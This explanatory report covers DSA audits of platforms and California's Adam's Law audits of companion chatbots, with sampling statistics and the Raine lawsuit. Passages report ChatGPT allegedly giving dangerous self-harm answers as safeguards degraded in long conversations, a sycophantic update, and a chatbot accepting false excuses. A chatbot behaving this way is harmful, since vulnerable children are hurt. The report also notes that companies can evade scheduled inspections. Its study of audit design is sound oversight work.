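In its audit of YouTube, EY gave no assurance "on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for TikTok and LinkedIn. A positive conclusion on Article 27 therefore means that YouTube described its main parameters correctly, not that its recommendations are safe. Holznagel calls the disclaimer a white flag, because the DSA requires auditors to have the expertise to audit algorithms and gives them access to the relevant data.

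He also found little sign of large-scale testing. For example, EY described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content. If Facebook failed to confirm 10% of reports, a single test would miss the fault 90% of the time. With 29 randomly timed tests, the chance of missing it would fall to about 5% (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

The option without profiling needs a more elaborate test. Suppose an auditor opens two accounts and watches only football on one and only baking on the other. After a week, she turns off profiling on both and compares their first 100 recommendations. Recommendations also vary by chance, so she makes the same comparison between two new accounts with no history, also with profiling off, and finds that they share 80 videos. If the football and baking accounts also share about 80, she has no evidence of profiling. If they share only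 30, their histories probably still affect the recommendations.

Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users in this way, but warn that session length or account settings can change the result. The auditor would also have to close the app, reopen it and repeat the comparison. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users' choice of a feed without profiling, but Holznagel found no mention of this as a problem in EY's audit.

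### The opinions so far

Companies published the first round of audits in late 2024 and the second in late 2025. The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Its publisher belongs to the same network as TikTok's auditor.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinions | 16 | 19 |
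| Positive conclusions on single obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Negative conclusions on recommender systems (Articles 27 and 38) | 13–25%, depending on the rule | None |

In 2025, only the pornographic site Stripchat received a fully positive overall opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion. Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions to having a higher share of them than any other service. But Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG counted that conclusion for every obligation in the article, so a few failures can be counted as many.

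The improvement in the table is also less certain than it looks, because the percentages for single obligations exclude those on which auditors reached no conclusion. If a platform has 90 positive conclusions and 10 negative ones, and its next auditor reaches no conclusion on five of the ten, the negative share falls from 10% to 5.3% even though the platform has not changed.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that in 2024 the consultancy FTI gave X negative conclusions on how it assessed and reduced risks. X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, which reached no conclusion on either in 2025. Of the 19 services audited in both years, only X and the marketplace AliExpress changed auditors.

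| Service | Auditor in 2024 | On risks (Articles 34 and 35), 2024 | Overall opinion, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | FTI | Negative on two main obligations | Negative (BDO) |
| Facebook and Instagram | EY | No conclusion on the main obligations | None |
| TikTok | KPMG | No conclusion on the main obligations | Negative |
| AliExpress | KPMG | No conclusion on the main obligations | Negative (new auditor) |
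| YouTube | EY | Positive, some perhaps with comments | Negative |
| Snapchat | EY | Positive, some perhaps with comments | Positive with comments |
| LinkedIn | Deloitte | Positive, some perhaps with comments | Negative |

In 2025, platforms most often failed to meet their obligation to tell people who had reported illegal content what the platform had decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors' conclusions on that obligation were negative in 43% of cases, up from 15% a year earlier. Auditors also found that platforms were slow to handle users' complaints and often did not prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content.

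These failures are easier to establish than a harmful recommendation because an auditor can compare the time of a report with the time of the reply. On recommender systems, auditors mostly asked for clearer explanations of how much weight each parameter has. But they found that no platform's internal controls were good enough to rely on without further tests.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the third-round reports published by 1 December 2026, when the round was still incomplete. FTI found for the second year running that Pornhub was failing to protect minors. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site. It argued that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy, but FTI rejected that argument.

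### Why auditors decline to conclude

In 2024, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, and KPMG reached none on six of TikTok's. Both firms said the Commission was investigating those obligations and might have evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, an association of accounting firms that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, had advised its members to withhold judgement in many such cases. Albert suspects the auditors also feared legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

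Holznagel considers these gaps illegitimate because nothing in Article 37 explicitly lets auditors skip an obligation under investigation. The DSA does allow for cases in which an auditor can't reach an opinion, so the accounting firms' position has some basis. But their argument that others may hold evidence they haven't seen would apply to every audit, and the rules require only reasonable assurance. EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully with its requests about the investigation.

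FTI's audit of X showed that auditors could reach a conclusion during an investigation. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation and advertising affected risks. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not produce that assessment. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy purely as a safeguard, since leaving the posts online can also create risks.

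X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, the unclear law and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. The company's answer still met the formal duty to respond.

### Auditors compared with the Commission

The Commission has acted on several obligations that auditors also examined or declined to judge.

| Obligation | Auditor | Commission |
|---|---|---|
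| X: assess and reduce risks | FTI, August 2024: negative. BDO, November 2025: no conclusion | Opened a case in December 2023; still undecided in December 2025 |
| TikTok: keep a public archive of adverts | KPMG, September 2024: no conclusion | Obtained binding commitments on advertising transparency in 2025 |
| Facebook: let users report illegal content and appeal decisions | EY, 2024: no conclusion on five of the rules | Opened a case in April 2024; preliminary findings against Meta in October 2025; binding commitments in 2026 |

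FTI reached its conclusion on X's handling of risk eight months after the Commission opened its case. That conclusion may be right, but 15 months later the Commission had still not issued a decision confirming it. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* put total DSA fines at €870 million by the end of August 2026. That total consists of fines of €120 million on X, €200 million on the marketplace Temu and €550 million on AliExpress. X's fine was for breaking transparency rules, not for its handling of risk.

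The Commission obtained changes from TikTok on a matter that KPMG had left open. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the KPMG journal Compact, reports that TikTok promised clearer labels on paid promotions and a public archive with more detail about each advert. An auditor could have checked whether TikTok's archive was complete by buying some adverts and looking for them there.

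Facebook's reporting system is the clearest example of a problem that auditors missed an opportunity to catch. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to report illegal content, which Meta agreed to cut to two. Users who appealed a decision could not explain why or attach evidence. An auditor could have found both problems in an afternoon by trying the system on a phone. The Commission published its preliminary findings almost 18 months after opening its case. It closed two other parts of the case without finding a breach, so an auditor who waits for the Commission may never get an answer.

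In the audit report that X (2025) published in late November, BDO withheld judgement on matters under investigation. On 5 December the Commission fined X €120 million. According to KPMG, X's archive of adverts lacked essential information and was hard to access. The Commission designated Temu in May 2024, but Temu had published no audit by December 2025. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Temu was fined in May 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment.

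These cases can't show how often auditors are wrong, because accounting firms tend to withhold judgement on the obligations that the Commission investigates. A fair comparison would require auditors to reach a conclusion on every obligation before the Commission publishes its findings. Even then, the Commission's decisions would be an imperfect standard, because it chooses which platforms to investigate and companies can challenge its decisions in court.

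### Vague criteria and paying clients

The DSA often uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without giving a number. EY's contract with Meta said EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, so it tested Facebook partly against Meta's own definitions. Meta defined answering complaints "without undue delay" as answering within 72 hours. It counted users as posting illegal content "frequently" from their seventh violation in a year, and then blocked them for 24 hours in the country concerned. These definitions are useful to the public, but an auditor who accepts them without question checks whether Meta follows its own rules, much as PwC did at Facebook.

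*From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compares the first audits to financial audits without standard procedures or definitions, and the results support the comparison. The DSA bans adverts based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted users' stated age as the test of certainty. For YouTube, EY reported that the platform had used several sources of data, but EY published no accuracy figure. Solarova and colleagues also found that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received positive ones with little published proof. Their study covers only four public reports, and the confidential versions may contain better evidence.

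Auditors can reply that the law is new and that Parliament and the member states left its terms open. Fixed standards might also suit one platform and not another, as Solarova and colleagues acknowledge. Holznagel still wants auditors to interpret the law, because any disagreements among them would help regulators and courts settle what it means.

More precise guidance seems to help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, under which asking users their age is not enough. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their procedures with the guidelines, which gives auditors a standard the company did not write.

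The audited company also pays the auditor, which is harder to fix. The ban on fees that depend on the result prevents the crudest kind of pressure, but a company can still replace an auditor whose conclusions it dislikes. X changed its auditor, though not necessarily for this reason, and some other EU rules even require companies to change auditors periodically. In its 2019 order on Facebook, the FTC dealt with the problem by giving itself a say in approving and removing the assessor. Researchers have also proposed public funding for auditors.

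### A four-day fault in a yearly audit

A yearly audit can easily miss a short fault. Suppose a recommender system shows violent videos to minors for four days, about as long as ChatGPT's sycophantic update lasted. If an auditor inspects the system on one random day a year, the chance that the fault is present is

4 / 365 ≈ 1.1%.

If she inspects it on twelve random days, the chance of meeting the fault at least once is

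1 − (361 / 365)¹² ≈ 12%.

Evenly spaced inspections are more efficient when they are frequent. An inspection every seven days would have a 57% chance of falling during the four-day fault, and one every four days would always do so. But a dishonest company could prepare for inspections on a regular timetable, so random ones are better against deliberate evasion. A company can also show an auditor something different from what its users see.

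An auditor could use logs to find this fault after it has ended, but the logs would have to record each video's category and whether the viewer was a minor. The auditor would also have to examine the figures day by day. If violent videos normally make up 0.1% of what minors see and the fault raises this to 2% for four days, the yearly average rises only to 0.12%, whereas a daily graph would show a twentyfold jump.

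The company also has to keep the logs long enough for auditors to use them. The first audits of the large social media platforms covered August 2023 to June 2024, so an auditor who began reading logs at the end of that period would have needed some that were ten months old. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been too short.

Even with perfect logs, a yearly audit can't protect users while a fault is happening. The public would have learned of a September 2023 fault only in late 2024. The auditor can still check whether the company's software flagged the fault at the time, how long staff took to respond, and whether they fixed the cause.

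Explanations written for users are a poor substitute for logs. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, even though those accounts had never commented on anything.

### ChatGPT's designation

ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot subject to these audits on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine. OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules. If its audits follow the timetable of the first platforms, the public will see the first report in spring 2028.

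It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the auditors will examine. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the new duties as applying to ChatGPT's search function. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about feeling lonely may never use that function.

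But the Commission also expects OpenAI to assess risks to users' mental wellbeing, and it can investigate the systems behind the service. Google's 2026 risk assessments already include the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots. If OpenAI's assessment covers only web searches, its auditor will have to decide whether that is enough.

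## California's audits of companion chatbots

California has passed Adam's Law, which will require audits of companion chatbots used by children. The law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, after seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI that August.

### What the Raine family counted

The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image in Adam's conversations for categories such as self-harm. The figures below are the family's claims, which no court had tested when OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025.

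| What the family counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages a week in December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages a week by April 2025 | more than 20 |
| Mentions of suicide by Adam | 213 |
| Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | 1,275 |
| Average use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours a day |

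Adam's family alleges that the last photograph he uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm even though it showed preparations for suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped any of the conversations.

The family's lawyers may have calculated some of the scores after Adam's death, although Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems had found the 377 messages. The family discovered the conversations by searching his devices, and the complaint takes the photograph's score from the Moderation API, a classifier that outside developers can also use. OpenAI's logs would show what its software flagged at the time and whether anyone saw the flags.

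If the counts are right, the weekly trend was a clearer signal than any single score. Only 23 messages in seven months scored above 90%, and a company with hundreds of millions of users will see many such messages from people who are in no immediate danger. But suppose that an account normally has 2.5 flagged messages a week and that they arrive at random. The standard deviation is then √2.5, or about 1.6, so a week with 20 is

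(20 − 2.5) / 1.6 ≈ 11

standard deviations above the baseline. Flagged messages tend to come in clusters, which makes the true scatter larger, but even at twice the scatter the rise would stand out.

OpenAI first responded by offering sympathy and saying it was reviewing the lawsuit (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). In its court filing of 25 November 2025, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It added that he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

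Both sides' counts can be correct. A chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between, so the number of referrals is weak evidence that the safeguards worked. An investigator would have to read the conversations in order to find out whether they did.

### What Adam's Law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026, having vetoed a stricter bill in 2025. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains the enacted text, which differs considerably from earlier versions. The site's summary above the text still describes one of those versions.

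The law counts a chatbot as a companion if it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, even if the company didn't design it for companionship. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Customer service chatbots are exempt.

A company must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. If it bars children, it has few other duties. If it admits them, it must do the following:

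- **Risk assessment.** Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the company must assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, as well as serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must summarise its test results, explain its methods and document how it reduces the risks it finds. A company that uses only public benchmarks must justify this.
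- **Crisis protocol.** The chatbot must refer a child to a crisis service when needed. If the company decides that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, unless this could seriously endanger the child, or give the child a direct connection to a helpline.
- **Default settings.** Unless a parent changes the settings, the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation to the next, with some exceptions from the age of 16. A session can last one hour and a day's use two hours, a little over half the daily average in the Raine complaint.
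- **Conduct.** The company must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour, including encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, excessive flattery and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.
- **Records.** If the company has notified a parent of a threat, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the relevant ones for at least three years.

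The crisis protocol alerts a parent or connects the child to a helpline, whereas the dispute over the Tumbler Ridge shooting was about reports to the police. The protocol also applies only if the company judges a threat to be credible and imminent, so a classifier could flag an account hundreds of times without triggering the alert or the three-year retention period.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of these duties start on 1 July. Penalties are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, according to the National Law Review. Only public prosecutors can seek them. Children and parents can sue for actual harm, but not because a company skipped its risk assessment or audit.

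### The child safety audit

Chatbots already on the market need a first audit by 1 January 2029, so one released in August 2027 can run for 16 months without an audit. Chatbots released after the deadline need an audit before launch. Further audits follow every two years. The company also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

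The auditor examines whether the company has "established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law. The report must describe those policies, the company's internal controls, the measures against each risk and the tests of those measures. The section does not require auditors to test the chatbot themselves. They can see all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company may make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes.

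Few people will read the full report. The company keeps it and sends California's attorney general a summary within 30 business days. A company officer must confirm that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The company must also publish a "high-level summary" on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can demand the full report "for cause", but the company may black out trade secrets and private details before handing it over. The report remains confidential, but the attorney general can use it to enforce the law.

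Companies with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year need no audit until 2032. That probably exempts many specialist companion apps, including ones whose users form stronger attachments than ChatGPT users do.

### Who may audit

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate law on auditors that California enacted a day earlier. Since AB 1405 should take effect by 1 January 2027, the shorter version should apply. The official digest, in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), can mislead readers because it says the lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, which is a rule from the longer version.

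The shorter version also leaves out detailed rules on independence, which AB 1405 supplies. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that day nobody may carry out an audit of this kind without registering. A registered auditor:

- may not have a financial or other interest in the company that would impair its independence, apart from a reasonable fee
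- may not audit its own work, such as a safety control it designed for the company
- may not assign someone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months, or let staff negotiate for a job there during the audit
- must report anything it did not assess, and any material gaps in its evidence or access
- must keep the evidence for its conclusions for at least ten years.

The duty to report gaps could be the most useful of these. It would have required PwC, in a report on Facebook, to disclose any information it knew it needed but didn't have, although an auditor can't report a gap it doesn't know about.

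Registration does not prove that an auditor is competent. Auditors describe their own methods and standards, and the register must include a notice that the state does not endorse them. Licensed accountants are treated as meeting the rules on independence and reporting if they follow their profession's standards, including those for attestation, the form of audit that served Facebook's users poorly. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

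The dates also leave a gap, because the first audits of existing chatbots are due by the day registration becomes compulsory. A company that orders its audit in 2028 could use an unregistered auditor, to whom AB 1405's independence rules would not apply. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but without the longer version's rules, it does not explain what independence involves.

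### Objections and amendments

In April 2026, CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) objected that some of the bill's duties applied to "users", which the bill did not define, and so might cover adults. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, the coalition also called the duties overly prescriptive and burdensome. The trade group TechNet objected to overlap with California's 2025 chatbot law, and the American Innovators Network argued that start-ups would bear disproportionate costs, according to the same analysis.

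Other groups wanted a stronger bill. The campaign group Oakland Privacy and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego said they would support it only with amendments.

The final text addresses several of the industry's objections. It applies most duties to children, repeals the overlapping rules for minors in the 2025 law, and exempts smaller companies from audits until 2032. It still affects adults, because a company must check their age or treat them as children. If a phone or app store can't supply a user's age, the company must follow standards that the attorney general is still writing. Eichen and Leong report that the draft standards accept age estimates from face scans and checks of government ID, but not a user's own statement. Protecting children's conversations may therefore require adults to give up more personal data.

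The amendments also made the audits less frequent and less open.

| | Version of June 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | One year | Two years, or sooner if the company finds a modification riskier |
| Audit rules | Attorney general must write them | No such duty; AB 1405 refers to recognised industry standards |
| Full report | Goes to the attorney general | Stays with the company unless the attorney general has cause to request it |
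| Researchers | Can obtain anonymised, aggregated audit data | No access |
| Attorney general's yearly public report | Required | Not required |
| Risk assessment | Must consider data from actual use | Must summarise the results of any evaluations |

The loss of data from actual use may matter most. A company can now base its risk assessment entirely on tests, without counting how often children's real conversations went wrong.

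The bill's three authors defended it as a necessary response to the risks that children face. In *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla), they called it a "comprehensive regulatory framework" and the strongest protection of its kind in the United States. Their earlier statement to the committee listed auditing standards written by the attorney general as one of the framework's main parts, but the law no longer requires such standards. The Senate passed the bill 39–0 in May (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026), and legislators last amended it on 28 August, three days before the final vote.

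### No failures in 3,000 conversations

Suppose an auditor decides to test a chatbot herself. She checks 3,000 randomly chosen conversations for dangerous answers about self-harm and finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. At the usual 95% confidence level, she can rule out any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate she can't rule out is

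p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%.

For large samples, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same answer. If the chatbot has a million conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day. The chatbot may have far fewer failures, or none, but she can't tell from her sample. To bring the limit down to ten a day, she would need to test 300,000 conversations without finding a failure.

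The calculation also assumes that she recognises every failure. If she misses half of them, perhaps because an answer looks harmless without the earlier messages, the limit doubles to 2,000 a day.

As with Claude's faulty servers, choosing what to test helps more than enlarging the sample. If 1,000 of the million daily conversations involve a child at serious risk, and the chatbot fails in half of these and nowhere else, it fails 500 times a day. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about three high-risk ones, and 22% of the time it would include no failures.

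If the company's classifier had marked the high-risk conversations, the auditor could check 60 of those instead. If the chatbot failed in half of all high-risk conversations, she would almost certainly find the problem. If she found no failures among the 60, the highest plausible failure rate in that group would be about 5%, or 50 failures a day, which is one-twentieth of the limit she could set by checking 3,000 random conversations.

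This works only if the classifier finds nearly all the high-risk conversations. The auditor would also have to check a sample of the conversations it did not flag, in case it misses messages like the photograph that allegedly scored 0%. And she would need access to the company's logs, since she can't identify these conversations from outside the company.

### Short tests and long conversations

A limit of 0.1% applies only to the kind of conversation the auditor sampled. Companies often test chatbots with prepared prompts that each get one answer, and such tests don't resemble the conversations of a teenager who returns every evening for months.

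The Raine complaint cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, in which GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The family argues that OpenAI had relied almost entirely on single prompts when it first tested GPT-4o. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop.

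On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a helpline at first, but give answers that violate those safeguards after many messages.

Even without such a decline, long use gives a chatbot more chances to fail. The complaint alleges that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day, of which about 325 would have been ChatGPT's. If each answer independently had a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous answer would be

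1 − 0.999³²⁵ ≈ 28%

in a day and about 90% in a week. A failure rate per answer and a failure rate per user are therefore very different results, and an audit report should state which it gives. The answers aren't really independent, either. Once a chatbot has accepted a false excuse for a dangerous question, it may accept it again, because the earlier exchange is still part of the conversation.

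Simulated users, which OpenAI now uses in some tests, are better than single prompts. They can hold a long conversation in minutes. But somebody has to decide how a troubled teenager would behave over several months, and nobody knows whether the simulation is realistic. With real users, the company might replace the model before a seven-month test ended.

Logs of real conversations avoid both problems. An auditor could choose accounts with a rising number of flags, read how ChatGPT's answers changed from week to week, and check what the company did after each flag. These logs are among the most private records a company holds, so the audit would need strict limits on copying and on how many people have access. The default time limits in Adam's Law may reduce the risk itself by shortening conversations, but they won't apply to a teenager the company mistakes for an adult.

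### What a credible audit needs

Researchers have set out stricter conditions for audits than California's. Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them question a model and read its answers. Auditors with access to the model's internals can use software to search for inputs that break its safeguards. If they can also see the company's documents and test results, they can aim their own tests at known weaknesses.

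*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. Auditors would be independent of the company, have deep, secure access to non-public information, and update their conclusions as systems change. The paper describes four levels of assurance, from an inspection over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deliberate deception by the company.

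| Condition | What California requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deep access | All documentation reasonably necessary | An explicit right to test the model or read logs |
| Independence | AB 1405's rules on conflicts of interest | An outsider's say in who gets the job; the company chooses and pays |
| Updating between audits | New risk assessments, and an extra audit if one shows more risk | An outside check on the assessment that decides whether to audit |

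The auditor might argue that "documentation" includes logs, and a cautious company might agree. But a company could provide only policies, training records and test summaries. The audit would then mostly examine procedures, as many of the EU's first audits of recommender systems did.

California's rules on auditor independence are weaker than those in the FTC's 2019 order on Facebook, because the regulator has no say in which auditor a company appoints. The longer version of the audit section would have banned payment that depends on the audit's result, but it would still have let the company choose its auditor. AB 1405 does not explicitly ban such payment, though its general rule on financial interests probably prevents it.

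Whether an update needs an extra audit depends on the company's own tests. Under Adam's Law, ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 would probably have counted as a substantial modification, so OpenAI would have had to assess its risk to children. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time, so the assessment might well have shown no increase in risk, and OpenAI could then have released the update without an extra audit.

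Outsiders will get some information between audits. Companies must accept incident reports from third parties, and the attorney general must open a public complaints system by 1 January 2028. An auditor could compare the complaints with a company's logs to check whether the company's software had already flagged the same conversations. California's 2025 law requires companies to report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, without identifying users, and the office will publish data from these reports.
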